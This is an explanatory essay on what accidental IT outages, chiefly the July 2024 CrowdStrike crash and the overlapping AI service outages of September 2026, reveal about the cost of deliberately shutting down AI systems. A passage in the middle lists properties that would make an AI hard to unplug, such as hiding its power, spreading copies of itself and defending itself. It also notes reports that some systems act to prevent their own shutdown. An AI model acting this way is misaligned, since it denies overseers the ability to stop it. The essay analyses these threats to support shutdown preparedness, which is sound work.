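# Accidental IT outages and the deliberate shutdown of AI systems: what one shows about the other

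## Accidental outages, deliberate shutdowns and the argument from one to the other

An IT outage is a period when a computer service doesn't work for the people who rely on it. Outages are usually accidents, caused by things like a bad software update, a data centre fire or a network failure. Companies and governments can also stop a service on purpose, and lawmakers and researchers have drafted plans for shutting down artificial intelligence (AI) in case a system becomes dangerous. There is little direct experience of stopping AI on a large scale, so people who want to know how much damage a shutdown would do study accidental outages instead.

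A common example is the crash of July 2024, when the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Just Security's *Our Lives Depend on the Cloud. Now What?* reports that 8.5 million Windows computers went down and Fortune 500 companies lost about $5.4 billion. The argument from such cases to AI is roughly that a brief accident did great damage, and deliberately switching AI off would do even more because it would last longer and reach further, so nobody could actually do it.

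The accident did great damage. A deliberate shutdown might do more, depending on conditions that vary a lot from case to case. Even then, whether the damage would be too great depends on what the shutdown would prevent.

### Who argues from outages

Commentators almost immediately saw the crash as a sign of how much people depend on technology. In AP's *Technology's grip on modern life*, published the same month, the forecaster Paul Saffo called people "utterly dependent on systems that we don't even know exist until they break", and the article described returning to pen and paper as increasingly difficult. Just Security's article put much of the blame on market concentration. Microsoft, Amazon and Google control about two thirds of the world market for cloud services (computing rented over the internet), so a small mistake can have widespread effects, and AI is already closely tied to the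 same services. Alegre (2024), in *Global Microsoft-CrowdStrike Outage Shows How Vulnerable We Are*, wanted people to plan analog backups and consider how they would carry on without the technology.

None of these writers was discussing whether to switch AI off. Because losing a service does so much harm, they advise preparing so that losing it does less, and that advice counts against the conclusion that AI couldn't be switched off.

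Outages of AI services have prompted the same reasoning. The Qatar Computing Research Institute took a ChatGPT outage of about twelve hours as a sign of growing dependence on AI for mental tasks. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption*, a working paper, treats the ChatGPT outage of December 2024 as a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances without a researcher arranging it. It draws on Reddit discussions and finds emotional attachment, practical reliance and altered habits of thought. However, people who go to Reddit to talk about an outage are a poor sample of users, and a short outage ends before most users have to find another way of working.

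Users sometimes find a substitute straight away. When Anthropic's Claude was unreliable for hours at a time over a couple of days in March 2026, Rowe (2026) switched to Google's Gemini and got the work done, but still came away feeling more dependent on AI than before. A person can depend heavily on AI but barely at all on any one company's AI, and an outage at one company mostly tests dependence on that company.

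A cluster of outages in November 2026 has made the subject topical again. Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, wondered whether the AI era would simply be less reliable. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, wrote that the frightening part was that nobody had attacked anything.

CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues most plainly that dependence on AI is a reason not to build an off switch. The opinion piece opposes a US bill that would make leading AI developers keep the means to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems. A kill switch here is the technical means, the legal power or both to stop an AI system quickly. The piece warns that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) are moving into banking, power grids and water systems, so a compulsory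 switch would create a point of failure for the whole US economy. Much of the concern is about misuse: an attacker might find the switch, or foreign customers might fear that Washington would use it on them. These objections are serious, but they are separate from the claim that a justified shutdown would do too much harm. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, starts from the same prospect of worldwide disruption and concludes only that organizations need a plan.

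Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give the most careful version of the argument. They argue that an organization can keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still be unwilling to do so because it has nothing to use instead. They don't think this is inevitable, since independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the job and rehearsed transitions all make an interruption less disruptive.

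### Why a system may be hard to unplug

Dependence is one obstacle among several. Officials at the UK Foreign Office once asked Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, whether people could just unplug an AI that got too dangerous, and he answered with six properties that make a system hard to unplug:

- Rapidity. The system gains power faster than anyone can react.
- Imperceptibility. People fail to notice its power, or its harmful ends, until late.
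- Robustness. It has spare parts and backups, so there is no single plug to pull.
- Dependence. Other valuable things rest on it and would suffer if it went.
- Defence. It can call on weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection, or merely threaten to.
- Expansionism. It copies itself or grows, so there is always more of it to find.

Each comes in degrees, and a high enough degree of any one can be sufficient by itself. Sourbut mostly sets aside the separate debate over whether an AI would itself act to prevent a shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) weighs the evidence that some leading systems already do so in some situations.

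Sourbut argues that dependence makes AI systems harder to unplug in two ways. The damage from unplugging them makes that choice less attractive to whoever has to decide, and it gives the particular people who would lose a livelihood or a comfort a reason to fight the decision. This is why he asks which "we" would do the unplugging. He expected dependence to be the first of the six to matter in practice, with emotional attachment to AI systems perhaps mattering as much as economic need.

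An accidental outage can test little of this beyond dependence, and only part of that. A crash shows the damage from losing a service, but not the conflict over a deliberate shutdown, because after a crash everybody wants the service back. It also gives no information about whether people would notice a dangerous system in time, or whether the system would have spread by then. On robustness, the evidence from CrowdStrike even suggests the opposite. If one faulty file can stop millions of machines, they share a single point of failure, which engineers try to avoid but which would make a deliberate shutdown easier.

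Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar division. They argue that a simple off switch works if people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Outages are relevant only to the third condition.

### Intent and warning

In an accidental outage, a service stops without anyone intending it, whereas in a deliberate shutdown, someone with the power to stop the service does so on purpose. Either can happen with or without warning.

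Alegre's list of things that could take computer systems down includes droughts and energy shortages, which people can often see coming for weeks. Some deliberate shutdowns, however, come without notice. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) calls for authorities to have emergency shutdown capacities, meaning the ability to shut dangerous systems down rapidly. Announcing such a shutdown a month ahead could defeat its purpose, since the system would go on doing harm in the meantime.

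An emergency shutdown is deliberate, but it is carried out at once with little or no warning, so it is as sudden as a crash. If a hospital loses its scheduling model without warning, the first hour is the same for staff whether an engineer made a mistake or a minister signed an order. Whoever orders a planned shutdown, by contrast, announces it far enough ahead for users to prepare. One form of planned shutdown is the phase-out, which proceeds in steps up to a deadline. Evidence from outages therefore applies best to emergency shutdowns, and applies to planned ones only with a lot of adjustment.

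Someone who stops a service on purpose can exempt hospitals, choose a quiet hour, tell users what is happening and reverse the decision if the damage becomes too great. None of this is possible when a faulty update stops the service. But after an accident, engineers all try to restore the service, while after a deliberate shutdown they may have orders not to.

Users can also prepare for an unannounced stoppage, as offices do with fire drills. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early framework for withdrawing AI models already in use, puts preparation ahead of monitoring, execution and recovery. If users have rehearsed for an emergency shutdown, it could go better than a planned one whose announcement users ignored.

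### What to compare

Six features of a stoppage most affect how much harm it does, and we can use them to compare cases as different as a software crash and a national internet blackout.

- Warning time is the time between the announcement of a stoppage and its start. For a crash it is zero.
- Duration is how long users go without the service. This can be much longer than the original fault. After the CrowdStrike update technicians often had to repair machines by hand, one at a time, and the disruption to airlines lasted more than a week.
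- Scope is which providers, models, users and places the stoppage covers.
- A substitute is another provider's service, or another model, that can do the same work in the meantime. Gemini was Rowe's.
- A fallback is a way of carrying on without the lost service, such as a weaker model, older software or manual work.
- Control of the restart is who decides when the service returns, and whether they are able to bring it back. If nobody has fixed a date, the shutdown is open-ended.

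Several of these affect each other. Widening the scope removes substitutes. Rowe could move to Gemini only because Gemini was still running. This matters a great deal for AI because an authority that thinks one company's model is too dangerous may well think the same of its closest rivals, which are the best substitutes. Sienicki and Sienicki note that redundancy can both help and hinder a shutdown, because spare capacity keeps essential services going but extra copies of the dangerous process make it harder to stop.

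If an authority can turn the service back on, it can limit the worst case, which makes the decision to stop less frightening. But the power to restart also makes the authority an obvious target for pressure from everyone who is losing money.

### A formula for the loss

A rough formula puts most of these points together:

loss = daily value of the service × share of that value left uncovered × days + cost of preparing

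The uncovered share is the part that neither substitutes nor fallbacks can replace. Warning time affects this share, because users with notice can arrange replacements, and it affects the cost of preparing, because they have to pay for those replacements. It therefore has no separate term.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service is worth 100 a day. It crashes for one day, and its users manage to do half of the work some other way. The loss is 100 × 0.5 × 1, or 50. Suppose instead that the authorities announce a year-long shutdown well in advance, and users arrange to cover 80% of the work. They then lose 20 a day, less than half the daily loss in the crash. Over 365 days they lose 7,300, plus whatever they spent on preparing.

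| Invented case | Daily value | Uncovered share | Days | Loss before preparation costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-day crash | 100 | 50% | 1 | 50 |
| Planned shutdown for a year | 100 | 20% | 365 | 7,300 |
| The same, with rival providers off too | 100 | 80% | 365 | 29,200 |

The bottom row shows the case where rival AI services did three quarters of the replacement work, so users can cover only 20% once those services stop too.

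The argument from outages is half right, and pointing out that a planned shutdown is milder day by day answers only part of it. Multiplying the crash's loss of 50 by 365 gives 18,250, which is two and a half times too high for the planned shutdown with rivals still running, because it ignores what people do when they have notice. But the shutdown's loss over a year is still 146 times the loss from the crash, and the running total passes the crash's after two and a half days. To keep a whole year's loss down to 50, users would have to cover more than 99.8% of the work.

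The formula's weakest point is probably its assumption that every day costs the same. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) has the same problem with electricity. To estimate the cost of severe blackouts, it supposes that 5–15% of demand in the European Union and the United States goes unmet for three months, and values each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000, a figure taken from outages lasting 8 to 16 hours. This is reasonable enough for rolling blackouts, where each district loses power for some hours and then gets it back, but extending a short outage's losses to an AI service that stays off for a year would be a guess. The daily loss might rise as backlogs grow and tired staff leave, or fall as people relearn old skills and other suppliers expand. Estimates from a one-day outage can't show which, and they may overstate even that day's loss, since some of the interrupted work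 gets done the day after.

An average also doesn't show who loses service. The uncovered 20% could be marketing copy or a hospital's drug checks. And the formula gives only the loss from stopping, not the harm that stopping would avoid. A loss of 7,300 is worth accepting to avoid a harm of one million, but not to avoid a harm of 1,000. So no damage figure, however large, can show on its own that a shutdown should be ruled out.

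People prepare more for a stoppage they expect to be long. In the invented example, raising coverage from 50% to 80% saves 30 a day, so it is worth spending up to 30 on that for a single one-day crash and up to 10,950 for a year's shutdown. A company without backup plans may have judged the odds of a short outage sensibly, but it would have every reason to make such plans if told to expect a year without the service. The poor fallbacks seen in a crash are the ones people keep for crashes, and with enough warning they would probably build better ones for a long shutdown.

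## The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, protects the computers of large organizations from hackers. Each protected computer runs a program called a sensor, which monitors the other programs and blocks anything that looks like an attack. Attackers keep changing their methods, so CrowdStrike keeps sending the sensors new patterns to look for. The faulty update of 19 July 2024 was a file of these patterns.

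### How one file stopped the machines

Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the memory, the disks and everything else that ordinary programs depend on. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that security companies want to be there because kernel software can see activity across the whole system, can load before most malware does, and is hard to disable, even for intruders with administrator privileges. But kernel code can't fail and restart the way an ordinary program can. If a word processor tries to read memory that isn't there, Windows closes the word processor, but if kernel code does the same, Windows stops the whole computer and shows a blue error screen.

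CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor program gradually, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent the pattern files to everyone at once, because they contain data rather than program code and have to keep up with new attacks.

In CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the company's engineers traced the crash to a miscount:

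1. In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks on named pipes, which are channels that programs on the same computer use to exchange data. The definition of this check listed 21 items to compare. The sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. Nobody noticed, because every test put a wildcard (a symbol that matches anything) in the 21st position, so the sensor never needed to look at the missing item. The pattern files that CrowdStrike sent out in March and April also had a wildcard there, and they worked.
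3. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent two new patterns, one of which asked for something specific in the 21st position. An automatic checker approved it, since the checker also assumed that there would be 21 items.
4. The sensors tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, and picked up whatever lay next in memory. They treated this as the address of some data, the address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

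A routine check on the length of the list would have prevented the last step. CrowdStrike added one six days later.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Only Windows computers that had a recent version of the sensor and were online during those 78 minutes could crash. Macs and computers running Linux, an operating system common on servers, were not affected, nor were computers that were switched off during that time.

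Withdrawing the file didn't help a computer that already had it. Falcon's kernel driver loads early while Windows is starting, so the computer could crash again before downloading the corrected version. A technician then had to start the machine in Safe Mode, which loads Windows without most added software, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, the technician might also need that machine's recovery key.

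Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, described the outage at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina where they worked. ECU recorded 8,647 crashes, equivalent to about 60% of its devices. Most of the machines recovered after a reboot once the corrected file was available, but 729, or about one in twelve, needed a technician. Reaching them still meant a lot of travel, since ECU also runs clinics in 110 locations. Given these figures, it seems too strong to say that the repair required manual access to every affected computer, as Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) did in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*.

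### The size of the damage

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published the day after the crash, put the number of affected computers at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft didn't explain how it had counted them. A week later it said it had received crash reports from only some of those devices, because it samples the reports and many customers don't send any, so it must have based the total partly on other information. Microsoft attributed the wide damage from such a small share of machines to CrowdStrike's use by many organizations that run critical services.

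The usual figure for the financial loss, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). Parametrix, which monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, estimated that the crash disrupted 124 of the 499 companies it examined (the Fortune 500 without Microsoft), at an average direct cost of about $44 million each. Healthcare companies lost the most, roughly $1.9 billion, and airlines lost about $860 million, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Parametrix didn't publish its model's formula, so outsiders can't check how it calculated the losses.

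The estimate excludes government agencies, small businesses and foreign companies outside the Fortune 500, as well as the knock-on losses of companies whose suppliers were down. The worldwide loss was therefore probably much higher than $5.4 billion. Insurers expected to pay for only a small part of it. Fortune (2024) gave two estimates of insured losses, one of $300 million to $1 billion and the other of $400 million to $1.5 billion.

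Delta Air Lines was the hardest-hit US carrier. In a filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), Delta told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. It estimated that it had lost $380 million in revenue and spent another $170 million, mostly on passengers' expenses and crews, while saving $50 million on fuel. The net cost of $500 million is well over half of what Parametrix estimated for all Fortune 500 airlines, although the two estimates used different methods.

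Other airlines with the same faulty file, including United and American, recovered sooner than Delta, according to Rogelberg's *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* (2024). CIO Dive reported that Delta cancelled 32% of its flights on the Friday of the crash and 36% on the Sunday, two days after CrowdStrike had withdrawn the file. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, explained that a crew-tracking tool couldn't process the number of changes the shutdown had caused. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's outdated systems and its refusal of their help, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. Delta sued CrowdStrike, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed it to try to prove gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025).

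Adding up what companies lost would also count some money as lost when it had only changed hands. Delta's lost revenue was mainly refunds and compensation to its customers, some of whom presumably spent the money on another airline. United's insurer has told a federal court that it owes United nothing for the crash because third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*. The total would leave out the days that passengers spent stranded in airports, except where an airline paid them for it.

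Tully and his colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, measured the outage at American hospitals without relying on anyone's account of it. They were already scanning the hospitals' internet connections to detect ransomware attacks, so they had two weeks of ordinary readings to compare with the day of the crash. Every three hours they counted how many of each hospital's public internet addresses responded, and flagged any drop of at least two standard deviations from the hospital's norm. They also checked every two and a half hours whether the hospitals' electronic records systems answered requests from outside software.

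At least one of these tests showed a disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. The records test found 128 failures that day, compared with an average of six a day beforehand, and the median downtime was 5.1 hours. In the address scans, 58% of the disruptions ended within six hours and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours. The researchers also tried to identify what 1,098 disrupted services did. They classed 239 as directly involved in patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to scans. More than half of the 1,098 were irrelevant to care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

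So 759 is a count of hospitals with detectable computer trouble, and Tully and colleagues had no data on whether patients were harmed. They also scanned the hospitals' networks only from outside. Such a scan could easily miss what happened at ECU Health, where the records system stayed up throughout but thousands of the computers that staff used to reach it crashed. On the other hand, a hospital whose outside connection stopped responding may have kept working normally inside. All the hospitals in the sample used records software from one company, Epic, so the 34% may not hold for the rest of the country.

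### Losing a service and losing the machines it runs on

Very little of this damage came from losing CrowdStrike's protection against intruders. Computers that hadn't received the bad file kept working and stayed protected, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. The computers that crashed lost their protection too, but Delta's planes stayed on the ground because Delta had lost the machines it used to run the airline.

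If CrowdStrike had switched Falcon off at 04:09 and left Windows alone, planes would have flown and hospitals could have looked up their patients' records. Customers would have been easier to attack, which might have become very expensive if it went on for weeks, but most of them would have had an ordinary Friday. Withdrawing an AI service is more like this than like the crash, because the people who used the model still have their computers, email, files and phones, and can do at least some of their work another way.

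How much people can still do after an AI model is shut down depends on how other software uses the model. If a hospital's ordering system won't send a prescription until the model has checked it, the hospital loses the ordering system too, and is in much the same position as the hospitals hit by the July 2024 crash. The method of shutdown also matters, because an order to stop serving one model leaves unrelated services running, whereas cutting the power to a data centre stops any that it hosts.

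After the crash, Microsoft advised security companies to keep as little as possible in the kernel and run the rest where it can fail and recover. Companies that build AI into their products could do something similar. If the AI were shut down, the hospital's ordering system could still let a doctor send the prescription, with a warning that nobody has run the usual check. The hospital would lose only the check, though sending unchecked prescriptions would carry some risk.

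In other ways the crash was easier to deal with than an AI shutdown might be. CrowdStrike had about 15% of the security software market, according to a Gartner estimate cited by Axios, and organizations using other products kept working. A traveller whose Delta flight never left could try another airline. A shutdown of every leading AI provider would leave far fewer alternatives. The day in September 2026 when several AI services were off at once is a better test of how people cope with that.

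People also knew within hours how to fix the computers, and nobody was arguing that they should stay off. ECU's staff had an email linking the blue screens to CrowdStrike by 4:45 a.m., less than five hours after the company released the file. Microsoft published repair instructions, assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, and worked with its competitors Amazon and Google.

The crash makes recovery look easier than it would be if an authority had shut down an AI model because it was dangerous. Turning the model back on might technically take minutes, but somebody would first have to decide that it was safe to restart, and there may be no fix as simple as deleting one bad file.

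### Why the loss can't be multiplied

If a crash cost $5.4 billion, it's tempting to work out a daily rate and multiply it by the length of an AI shutdown. The first difficulty is deciding how many days the $5.4 billion covers. The faulty file was out for 78 minutes, Delta cancelled flights for five days, and ten days after the crash CrowdStrike was still reporting on how many machines had come back. The choice changes the answer tenfold:

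| Days assumed for the $5.4 billion loss | Implied loss per day | The same rate for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.4 billion | $1,971 billion |
| 5 | $1.08 billion | $394 billion |
| 10 | $0.54 billion | $197 billion |

Choosing a different number of days wouldn't fix this, because the loss didn't arrive at a steady rate. Much of it came from being caught by surprise. The Fortune 500 would lose $5.4 billion every day for a year only if the computers crashed again each morning, technicians had to go around fixing them again, and airlines had to refund another set of tickets they had sold expecting the planes to fly.

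An airline that expected to be without a system for a year would sell fewer tickets, earn less profit, lay off staff and perhaps go bankrupt. The crash provides almost no evidence about the size of these losses, which are different from refunds and hotel bills. In terms of the loss formula, a crash measures the uncovered share when users have had no time to cover anything.

Scaling up CrowdStrike's loss by market share is also not a valid way to estimate the cost of all security companies failing in the same way at once. CrowdStrike had 15% of the market, so the calculation multiplies its loss by 100/15, or about 6.7, and gives $36 billion. But the CrowdStrike crash disrupted 25% of the Fortune 500, and the same multiplication would put the share disrupted by the larger failure at 167%, which is impossible.

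One reason for this absurd result is that CrowdStrike's customers aren't a representative 15%. According to Fortune, they included nearly 60% of the Fortune 500. Another reason is that losses overlap. An airline can cancel a flight only once, however many of its suppliers fail, so adding up the damage from separate failures will count some flights twice.

With AI services, the error could also go the other way. Suppose two providers each do half of some work worth 100 a day, and 90% of either one's work can move to the other if it stops. The loss from one provider stopping is then 5 a day. Doubling that gives 10 for both, but if both stop, the work has nowhere to go and the loss is 100 unless users have another fallback. An estimate based on single outages would therefore be far too low for a joint one.

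Parametrix warned insurers not to rely on the CrowdStrike crash as their main evidence for modelling failures of cloud providers. Healthcare companies were among the worst hit in July 2024, but they were less exposed in Parametrix's analyses of outages at Amazon, Microsoft and Google's cloud services. Of the 6,000 technology companies that Parametrix monitors, about 700 reported interruptions on the day of the crash, compared with around 300 on a normal working day, but some earlier outages had produced more than 1,000 reports. If the loss estimate for a security product's failure doesn't apply well to a cloud outage, there's even less reason to expect it to apply to a deliberate AI shutdown.

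### Hidden dependence, untested plans and slow recovery

The crash is much better evidence about how organizations fail than about how much an AI shutdown would cost. It exposed a dependence that many organizations probably hadn't thought about. Airlines, banks and hospitals had each bought a security product to reduce their own risk, and together they had given one company the ability to stop them all at once. Parametrix described this as a protective measure that had unintentionally concentrated risk.

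Customers could keep their sensors a version or two behind, so that others would discover any faults first. But this setting didn't apply to pattern files, so a sensor running an older version could still receive the bad file at the same time as the others. Delta's lawsuit alleges that CrowdStrike installed the file without Delta's knowledge or consent.

Dependence of the same kind could easily go unnoticed in AI services. A company might buy its customer-service software from one firm and its document search from another, and believe it had two independent suppliers when both products relied on the same model. Unless it asked the suppliers, it might not learn this until the model stopped working.

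After the crash, CrowdStrike began releasing pattern files in stages, first to a small test group and then more widely if nothing went wrong. The authority behind a planned shutdown could similarly switch the service off for a few users first and look for unexpected failures before going further. In an emergency shutdown there might be no time for this, so the authority would have to find the hidden connections in advance.

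Many organizations had fallback plans that their staff had never used. A doctor told Fortune (2024) that every computer at his clinic was down and his team was writing everything by hand, which slowed the whole clinic. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff switched to paper. Its chief preparedness officer, Paul Biddinger, guessed that perhaps half the staff had never really worked on paper. In Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*, he said that doctors were used to software prompting them for each detail of a drug order, but the old paper forms just had a blank space. He also said that laboratory staff had to phone results to doctors and couldn't keep up with thousands of tests a day.

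The hospitals have since added boxes to the forms for details such as the dose and the time, and have been training staff to use computers that keep local copies of essential records. They could have made these cheap improvements before the crash if a drill had shown they were needed. Plans for losing an AI system would probably have similar gaps, because a manager can write "staff will do this manually" without checking whether any current staff know how.

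ECU Health did better. Dennis and colleagues reported that its hospitals continued to operate as usual and had most devices working within 24 hours. They were describing their own employer, but they also reported its mistakes, including that the executive on call didn't hear about the crashes until more than two hours after the first reports. They acknowledged some luck too, because the file arrived just after midnight, when few people were working, so many of the servers that deliver the records system weren't in use and never crashed. Many of the mobile phones that ECU had given clinical staff a few months earlier also kept working, and nurses could use them when giving medication.

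Finally, recovery took far longer than removing the fault:

| Event | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| CrowdStrike withdraws the file | 78 minutes after release |
| Median downtime of hospital records connections | 5 hours |
| ECU Health closes its command centre | 32 hours after release |
| Delta's cancellations | 5 days |
| CrowdStrike reports about 99% of Windows sensors back online | 10 days after release |

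The last row compares the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the crash. It covers all sensors, including the many that never went down, and the number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week. By then, the number was roughly back to normal.

Delta's delay is the most relevant to AI, because it had less to do with repairing computers. While the machines were down, crews and aircraft ended up in the wrong places, and the tool for reassigning them couldn't process so many changes at once. A provider that restores an AI model from its own data centres wouldn't need to visit its customers' machines, so that part of the recovery could be much quicker than CrowdStrike's. The customers would still have a backlog, and systems that worked well on a normal day might fail under it. An authority could therefore reverse an emergency shutdown after an hour and still face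 several days of disruption.

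## Several AI services off at once: September 2026 and China's exam days

When one AI service fails, its users can often switch to another. On 3 September 2026 this was much harder, because ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (the chatbot made by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI) all had outages within the same few hours. In June 2025 and again in June 2026, Chinese AI companies deliberately and simultaneously switched off photo recognition and similar features while students sat the national university entrance exam.

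### The outages of 3 September 2026

All three companies publish records of their incidents, which give roughly these times in UTC:

| Service | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | 17:07 | An outage at its data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |

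CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* gives the start times for Claude and Grok. Claude's trouble ended at 16:16, according to Anthropic's updates, copied in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #6939* (2026). OpenAI opened its incident at 14:58, applied a fix at 15:50 and declared the problem over at 16:55, according to Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026). However, a spokesperson told WIRED that the error had started at 14:43.

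Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were in trouble together for 93 minutes, which matches the time from 14:43 to 16:16. This is probably too long, because it assumes that ChatGPT kept failing after OpenAI's fix. If the fix worked at once, the overlap was 67 minutes. By 15:25 Anthropic was reporting errors only in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and its newer Fable 5.1 was back to normal, so ChatGPT, Grok and all the affected Claude models were failing at once for at most 42 minutes.

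Even then the services weren't completely off. OpenAI and Anthropic described "elevated errors", meaning more requests than usual failed while others got through. Anthropic's list of affected models, which it called exhaustive, didn't include its smaller Sonnet and Haiku models, so some customers may have been able to switch to a weaker model from the same company.

### Did the outages have a common cause?

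Claude and Grok began to fail within seven minutes of each other. People quickly suspected a shared supplier, but the obvious candidates seem to have been working. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services, and Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, said its services were normal, according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*.

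The Memphis data centre is a more promising explanation. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic had announced a computing partnership with SpaceX in May, according to WIRED. If part of Claude was running in Memphis, a single failure there could explain both the Claude and Grok outages. But SpaceXAI didn't name the partners, and Anthropic didn't blame an outside supplier, so this is plausible but unproven. ChatGPT's trouble started 80 minutes after Claude's, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't involve any other company.

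The evidence that Google's Gemini also failed is much weaker. Some users reported slow or failed responses, but Google hadn't acknowledged an incident when CircleID and Ticong wrote about it, and CircleID found nothing for that day in Google's public records. Ticong left Gemini out of the overlap calculation because reports gave different start and end times. Gemini might have slowed down because many people switched to it from the other services, or people may just have been quicker to report a glitch while AI outages were in the news.

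### How substitutes fail together

Competing AI services can rent machines or network connections from the same company. If that company has a fault, users lose their usual service and its substitute at the same time.

An outage at OpenAI on 23 July 2026 shows how a supplier's failure can disrupt an AI company's services. OpenAI (2026) traced it to a network maintenance failure at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in and out of one region. ChatGPT, Codex and the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models all had errors. They had started to recover after three and a half hours when the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic disrupted them again, and full recovery took more than three hours longer. Any rival relying on the same connections could have gone down as well. But the July outage was at one AI company, and nobody has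 shown that a shared supplier took down two of them on 3 September.

Substitutes can also fail because too many people turn to them. Suppose three services each receive 100 requests a second and can handle 120. One fails, and its users split evenly between the other two. Each now receives 150 requests a second and can't answer 30 of them. A lot of software automatically resends failed requests, so 180 arrive the next second, then 210, and so on until people give up.

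Engineers can stop this by rejecting some requests early, which they call load shedding, and by turning off automatic retries. The two remaining services would then stay up and together handle 240 of the original 300 requests, leaving a fifth of the work undone.

OpenAI has run short of capacity several times without any rival failing first. On 10 February 2026, some of the machines serving paying ChatGPT users hadn't fully returned to service after an earlier reallocation. There weren't enough machines for the morning's traffic, and conversations failed for 105 minutes. OpenAI shed load, disabled some retries and brought in more machines, a few of which were incompatible and caused further errors (OpenAI, 2026).

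On 14 July OpenAI had enough machines but sent too much of its web traffic to a small group of them, and some people couldn't load ChatGPT or sign in for about 40 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). In March an internal scheduling system had run a large batch of queued jobs all at once, which cut capacity for half an hour (OpenAI, 2026).

These incidents suggest that an AI company may not have much spare capacity for a competitor's customers, particularly at a busy time of day. They don't show that such customers have caused an outage. On 3 September Claude failed first, so people leaving Grok or ChatGPT can't have started its outage. A machine-written summary in IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) says that Claude's users saw "overloaded" messages, but a service can become overloaded by losing machines as well as by gaining users. It is more plausible that a competitor's customers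 contributed to ChatGPT's outage, because Claude and Grok had both been failing for over an hour when it began. Extra users may have made ChatGPT's routing error worse, but OpenAI didn't mention them.

An authority planning to shut down one AI company's models would have to consider whether rivals could absorb the displaced users. If they couldn't, the order would disrupt services it wasn't meant to affect. In an emergency the authority might not be able to warn the public, but it could perhaps warn the rivals an hour ahead, so that they could turn off retries and give hospitals priority over people generating images.

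Capacity also affects the restart. After a routine update went wrong in June 2025, OpenAI started reinstalling the affected machines at 2 a.m. and had everything back at 3 p.m. Turning a large AI service back on could therefore take most of a day, even if everyone agreed it was safe.

### China's exam days

The gaokao, China's university entrance exam, takes place every June and largely decides which university a student can attend. About 13.4 million students took it in 2025. Chatbots could answer a photographed exam question in seconds, so the leading Chinese AI companies restricted them during exam hours from 7 to 10 June to prevent cheating.

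The services restricted different features. Ding (2025) reported in *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam* that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi suspended photo recognition. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted photos but wouldn't answer questions about a test paper. According to City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026), Alibaba's Quark app stopped answering questions during the exams but could still recognize ordinary pictures, and DeepSeek also had restrictions.

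In 2025 many users seem to have learned of the restrictions only when an app refused a request. Several chatbots displayed messages saying the function was unavailable to keep the exam fair. Doubao showed some users a message saying their picture broke its rules, which wouldn't have helped them work out when to try again. The restrictions also affected some university students by mistake, according to Mothership's *China shuts down AI tools during national 'gaokao' exams to prevent cheating* (2025).

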